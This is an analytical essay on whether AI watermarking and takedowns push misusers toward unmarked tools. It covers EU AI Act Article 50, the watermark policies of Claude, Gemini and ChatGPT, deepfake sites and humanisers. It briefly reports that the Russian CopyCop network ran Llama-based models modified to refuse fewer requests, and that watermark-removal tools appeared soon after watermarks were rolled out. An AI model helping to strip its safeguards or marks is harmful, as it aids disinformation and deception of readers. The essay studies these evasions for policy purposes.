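Booters, which are websites that sell cyberattacks, are a closer comparison. For a few tens of dollars a month, a customer with no technical skill can have a booter flood a website with traffic until it fails. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. When a large hacking forum shut the section where booters advertised, attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018,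 which combined arrests with the closure of several sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

Broad action probably worked better because customers had fewer places to go. British police also bought search ads telling people who looked for booters that booter attacks are illegal. While the ads ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets kept rising. The ads didn't shut down any sites, so they may have worked by deterring new customers, who had not yet learned where else to look.

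The market has since become harder to disrupt. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two international operations, in December 2022 and May 2023. About half of the sites seized in the first operation came back, typically within a day. These sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40%, and for about six weeks at most. The second operation had little effect on attacks.

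The loss of visitors while attacks continued resembles the chatbot example, but displacement may explain only part of it. Police had left many booters alone, and some of the attacks had been coming from those all along.

### What companies must mark

Whether someone can find an unmarked alternative depends partly on the law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment passed that July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Companies based outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use their systems' output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

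Article 50 also requires organisations and professionals to put a visible label on deepfakes they publish. It does not cover private individuals, and the Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals whose deepfakes concern matters of public interest, but the Commission's published answers mention no such exception.

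The marking duty also has gaps. It excludes standard editing. It also excludes source code, so it doesn't help a programming course like Purdue's. The most important gap is for open-weight models, because the duty applies to a system, meaning a product supplied to users, and not to a model on its own. A company that runs an open-weight model on its website for European customers has to mark the output, but a person who downloads the same model and uses it at home does not.

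The EU considered closing this gap through a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply. The first draft, described in Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), proposed that makers of open-weight models build a mark into the model during training. Such a mark would appear in the output of every copy unless someone removed it. The final version only encourages model makers to add marks. Slaughter and May, a law firm, calls this a significant change but notes that it fits the law, whose duties apply only to systems.

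WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, had urged the drafters to keep the measure. It argued that without it, informal users of open-weight models, including "motivated disinformation actors", would have no obligation at any point. It acknowledged the technical difficulties. Anyone skilled enough to modify a model might remove the mark, so the measure would mainly have affected people who download a model and use it unchanged. There is no comparison showing what share of misusers do this.

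By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for AI providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Those three companies' products may still carry marks, since a company can comply with the law without signing, and China has marking rules of its own.

### What the largest chatbots mark

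The three best-known chatbot companies have interpreted their duties differently.

| Chatbot | Where its text carries a watermark | Text produced through other companies' software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Worldwide | Watermarked |
| Gemini | In the app and on the website, since May 2024 | Watermarked, according to a forum reply |
| ChatGPT | In the EU, under a plan announced in October 2026 | Watermarked only if the software's developer opts in |

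Anthropic describes Claude's marking in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which lists both older and new models. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the watermark in Gemini more than two years before the law required one. The forum reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* corrects an earlier answer that said the API's text had no watermark. Southern (2026) describes ChatGPT's arrangements in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

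Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark extends beyond the EU because the company does not yet have a lasting way to restrict it to one region, and that the company is still considering other approaches. The worldwide coverage might therefore not be permanent.

A watermark deters misuse only if someone who matters to the user can detect it. Anthropic currently gives its detector to selected organisations, including regulators, news media and educational institutions. OpenAI is starting with researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Most teachers cannot yet check an essay for either watermark. Even when they can, a university would have to run a separate check on each essay for each company's watermark. If five detectors each wrongly flagged one human-written essay in 1,000, and their errors were independent, running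 all five would wrongly flag about five in 1,000.

Anthropic's watermark also does not identify the user, so someone who publishes propaganda anonymously has much less reason to avoid it than a student who hands in an essay under her own name.

### Whether users leave a marked service

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year, but that the company was divided over whether to release it (The Verge, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*). In an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

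This is the only well-known figure on switching, and it is weak evidence about misuse. The survey asked what people expected to do, and someone who uses ChatGPT less has not necessarily moved to a rival. It also covered users in general, who may dislike a watermark for reasons unrelated to cheating. In the same survey, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations.

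Honest users still have some reason to worry, because Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it chooses few of the words, and the watermark may be too faint to detect. But a translation is fully watermarked, because Claude chooses every word. If a Spanish researcher writes a paper herself and has Claude translate it, the translation would carry the same signal as a paper Claude wrote. If she moves to an unmarked service, Anthropic loses a user without any reduction in misuse.

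Watermarking is unlikely to drive people away by making the writing worse. Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and others unmarked ones, and found no significant difference in how often they rated the answers good or bad. The test did not show how people react to learning that a watermark exists, which is what matters for whether they move to other tools.

None of the three companies seems to have published figures on users who left because of a watermark, but researchers could use the companies' different policies to study this. Outside the EU, Claude has a watermark and ChatGPT does not, the reverse of the situation OpenAI asked about. Inside the EU, both have one or will soon. Researchers could survey the same students in France and Britain several times and ask which chatbots they use and whether they have used them against the rules. If French students who misuse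 AI leave ChatGPT for unmarked tools more often than British students do, displacement is a likely explanation.

Such a study would have to measure whether students know about the watermark. It would also have to separate the effect of ChatGPT's change from the effects of other changes made to comply with the same law. Results from the first few months would probably understate how many students switch to other tools, since students have little reason to leave ChatGPT before any of their teachers can read the watermark.

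OpenAI's hesitation shows how the risk of losing customers to rivals that don't mark their output can discourage a company from marking its own. This can happen even if every company would accept a rule that bound them all. Article 50 removes much of that disadvantage within the EU because it applies to all providers. It should therefore reduce switching between large chatbots, but make open-weight models relatively more attractive to anyone who wants to avoid a mark.

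### Image generators and downloadable models

People who wanted unmarked images had many generators to choose from before Article 50 took effect. In 2025 Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% added an adequate machine-readable mark and only 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. Users needed no skill to avoid an adequate mark, because most of the 50 generators didn't add one.

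These generators were available whether or not anyone was trying to avoid a mark, so the study measures the opportunity for displacement, not displacement itself. Repeating it in 2027 would show how far the law has reduced that opportunity. Weighting each generator by its number of users would make the repeat most informative, because one large service may matter more than twenty small ones.

Hawkins and colleagues (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to produce images of particular individuals, 96% of them women. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many of the models were apparently intended for making sexual images without consent. One person may download dozens of models and never use most of them, so the number of people making images must be far lower than 15 million.

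The downloads are also weak evidence that marking drives people away. The largest companies' generators block requests for sexual images of real people, so most people who wanted such images could not have made them there even without a mark. If anything drove them elsewhere, it was probably these blocks. Many may never have tried a mainstream service.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the supply of AI systems intended for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and of general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban should remove some of the easiest options, such as websites that undress people in photographs for a small fee, at least where the authorities can act against the operator. However, it cannot remove models that people have already saved on their own computers.

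### After MrDeepfakes closed

The closure of a large website can show whether people follow their community elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. Han and colleagues had counted about 43,000 videos on the site, with more than 1.5 billion views. Members also used its forum to exchange advice and buy and sell custom videos.

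No one seems to have reliably counted how many members stopped making deepfakes and how many moved elsewhere. Traffic to similar sites could not show this, because viewers greatly outnumber makers and a new site may attract people who never used the old one. Researchers would need to recognise the same makers elsewhere, by usernames or distinctive features of their videos, and would still miss anyone who had moved to a private group.

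Vu and colleagues found that booter customers were slow to return even to sites that closely resembled the old ones, so MrDeepfakes' makers probably lost much of their audience and many of their buyers. That loss reduces the reward for making a video and leaves newcomers with fewer people to learn from. However, experienced makers kept their software and skills, and those with regular buyers may have needed only a new way to contact those buyers.

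### A Russian network with its own models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the clearest case of a group switching to models it runs itself. Its early articles showed signs that it used OpenAI's models. In 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, concluded that the network now relied on its own copies of models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, modified to refuse fewer requests. CopyCop created at least 200 new websites that year.

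In October 2024, the Washington Post reported on documents suggesting that the network moved because the man behind its sites had difficulty getting access to Western AI systems and needed a generator of his own. According to the documents, an officer of Russian military intelligence then paid him. Watermarks cannot have been the reason for the move, because ChatGPT had none at the time. Restricted access seems to have made the network switch tools without reducing its output.

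The move also deprived investigators of evidence. An AI company can learn a lot from an operator's requests to its chatbot, but it sees nothing when he runs a model on his own server. Banning such an operator may still be right, but the company loses sight of his work while making it only somewhat more expensive.

One network is too little evidence to tell how often this happens. CopyCop had a sponsor who could pay for a server, and it mostly rewrites news articles, which a modest model can do well. Other operators have stayed with American chatbots or returned to them after a ban, which suggests that many find the alternatives worse, or at least less convenient. The chatbots' advantage will shrink for any task that open-weight models become good enough at.

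### The demand for humanisers

Using a humaniser is concealment more than displacement, because the user usually keeps the same chatbot and hides the result. If students move to another chatbot, both the detector's flags and the first company's usage fall, whereas if they start using humanisers, only the flags fall. An AI company could help researchers tell the two apart by sharing its total usage by students, though that total would not show how much of the usage broke a rule.

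Demand for humanisers appears to be large. NBC News reported in January 2026 that 43 of them had a combined 33.9 million website visits in October 2025. The count came from Joseph Thibault, whose company sells academic integrity software and so benefits from concern about cheating. Many of the visits must be from the same people, and some are from honest students who fear a false accusation.

Watermarks quickly created a similar market for tools meant to remove them. InfoQ (2026) reports that open-source developers released some within hours of the rollout. This shows that some people wanted to remove watermarks, but not that the tools work or that many misusers have adopted them. Southern reports that editing could weaken OpenAI's watermark in the company's own tests.

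Humanisers also generate text, so Article 50 seems to require those available in the EU to mark their output. One that complied would lose much of its appeal. The authorities may find it hard to enforce the rule against small sellers abroad, who can reopen under a new name as booters do. Payment companies might have more success, since most humanisers charge subscriptions. The banks' campaign against pirated software worked in much the same way.

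### Whom default marking still reaches

Supporters of marking by default reply that switching tools takes effort and skill, and that many people who misuse AI show little of either. Good evidence supports this. The reviewers ICML caught had pasted in a chatbot's text without reading it closely enough to notice an odd phrase. Most people who upload AI music to Deezer also seem to have kept using generators its detector recognises, though they had little to lose by doing so.

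The argument applies best to people who misuse AI occasionally and on impulse. A student with an essay due at midnight, an overworked reviewer, or someone making a fake picture of a politician to amuse friends will probably use the AI tool they already have open. If the company automatically marks that tool's output, the mark can expose them even if they have never heard of it. But it can deter them only if they know about it and still wouldn't bother to avoid it.

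That combination is plausible where the gain is small. Someone who would save 20 minutes by misusing a chatbot once has no reason to spend an hour finding and learning another tool. If she expects to save 20 minutes every week, she recovers the hour in three weeks. Default marking should therefore deter occasional misusers more than habitual ones, who each account for more misuse.

The argument applies poorly to people who misuse AI for a living or on behalf of a government. They can spread the cost of moving over thousands of items, and CopyCop's sponsor paid that cost. The argument also fails for people whose requests mainstream services already refuse, including many makers of sexual deepfakes, because they have had to look for other tools anyway.

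Careless people also don't always need to acquire the skill themselves. Students can subscribe to a humaniser, and customers on MrDeepfakes could order a video from someone else. People can therefore pay to avoid some of the effort that would otherwise keep them from leaving a marked service, and the price can fall as sellers compete. A yearly survey asking students what they would do if their usual chatbot were watermarked, and what they believed the alternatives cost, would show whether they were becoming more likely to switch.
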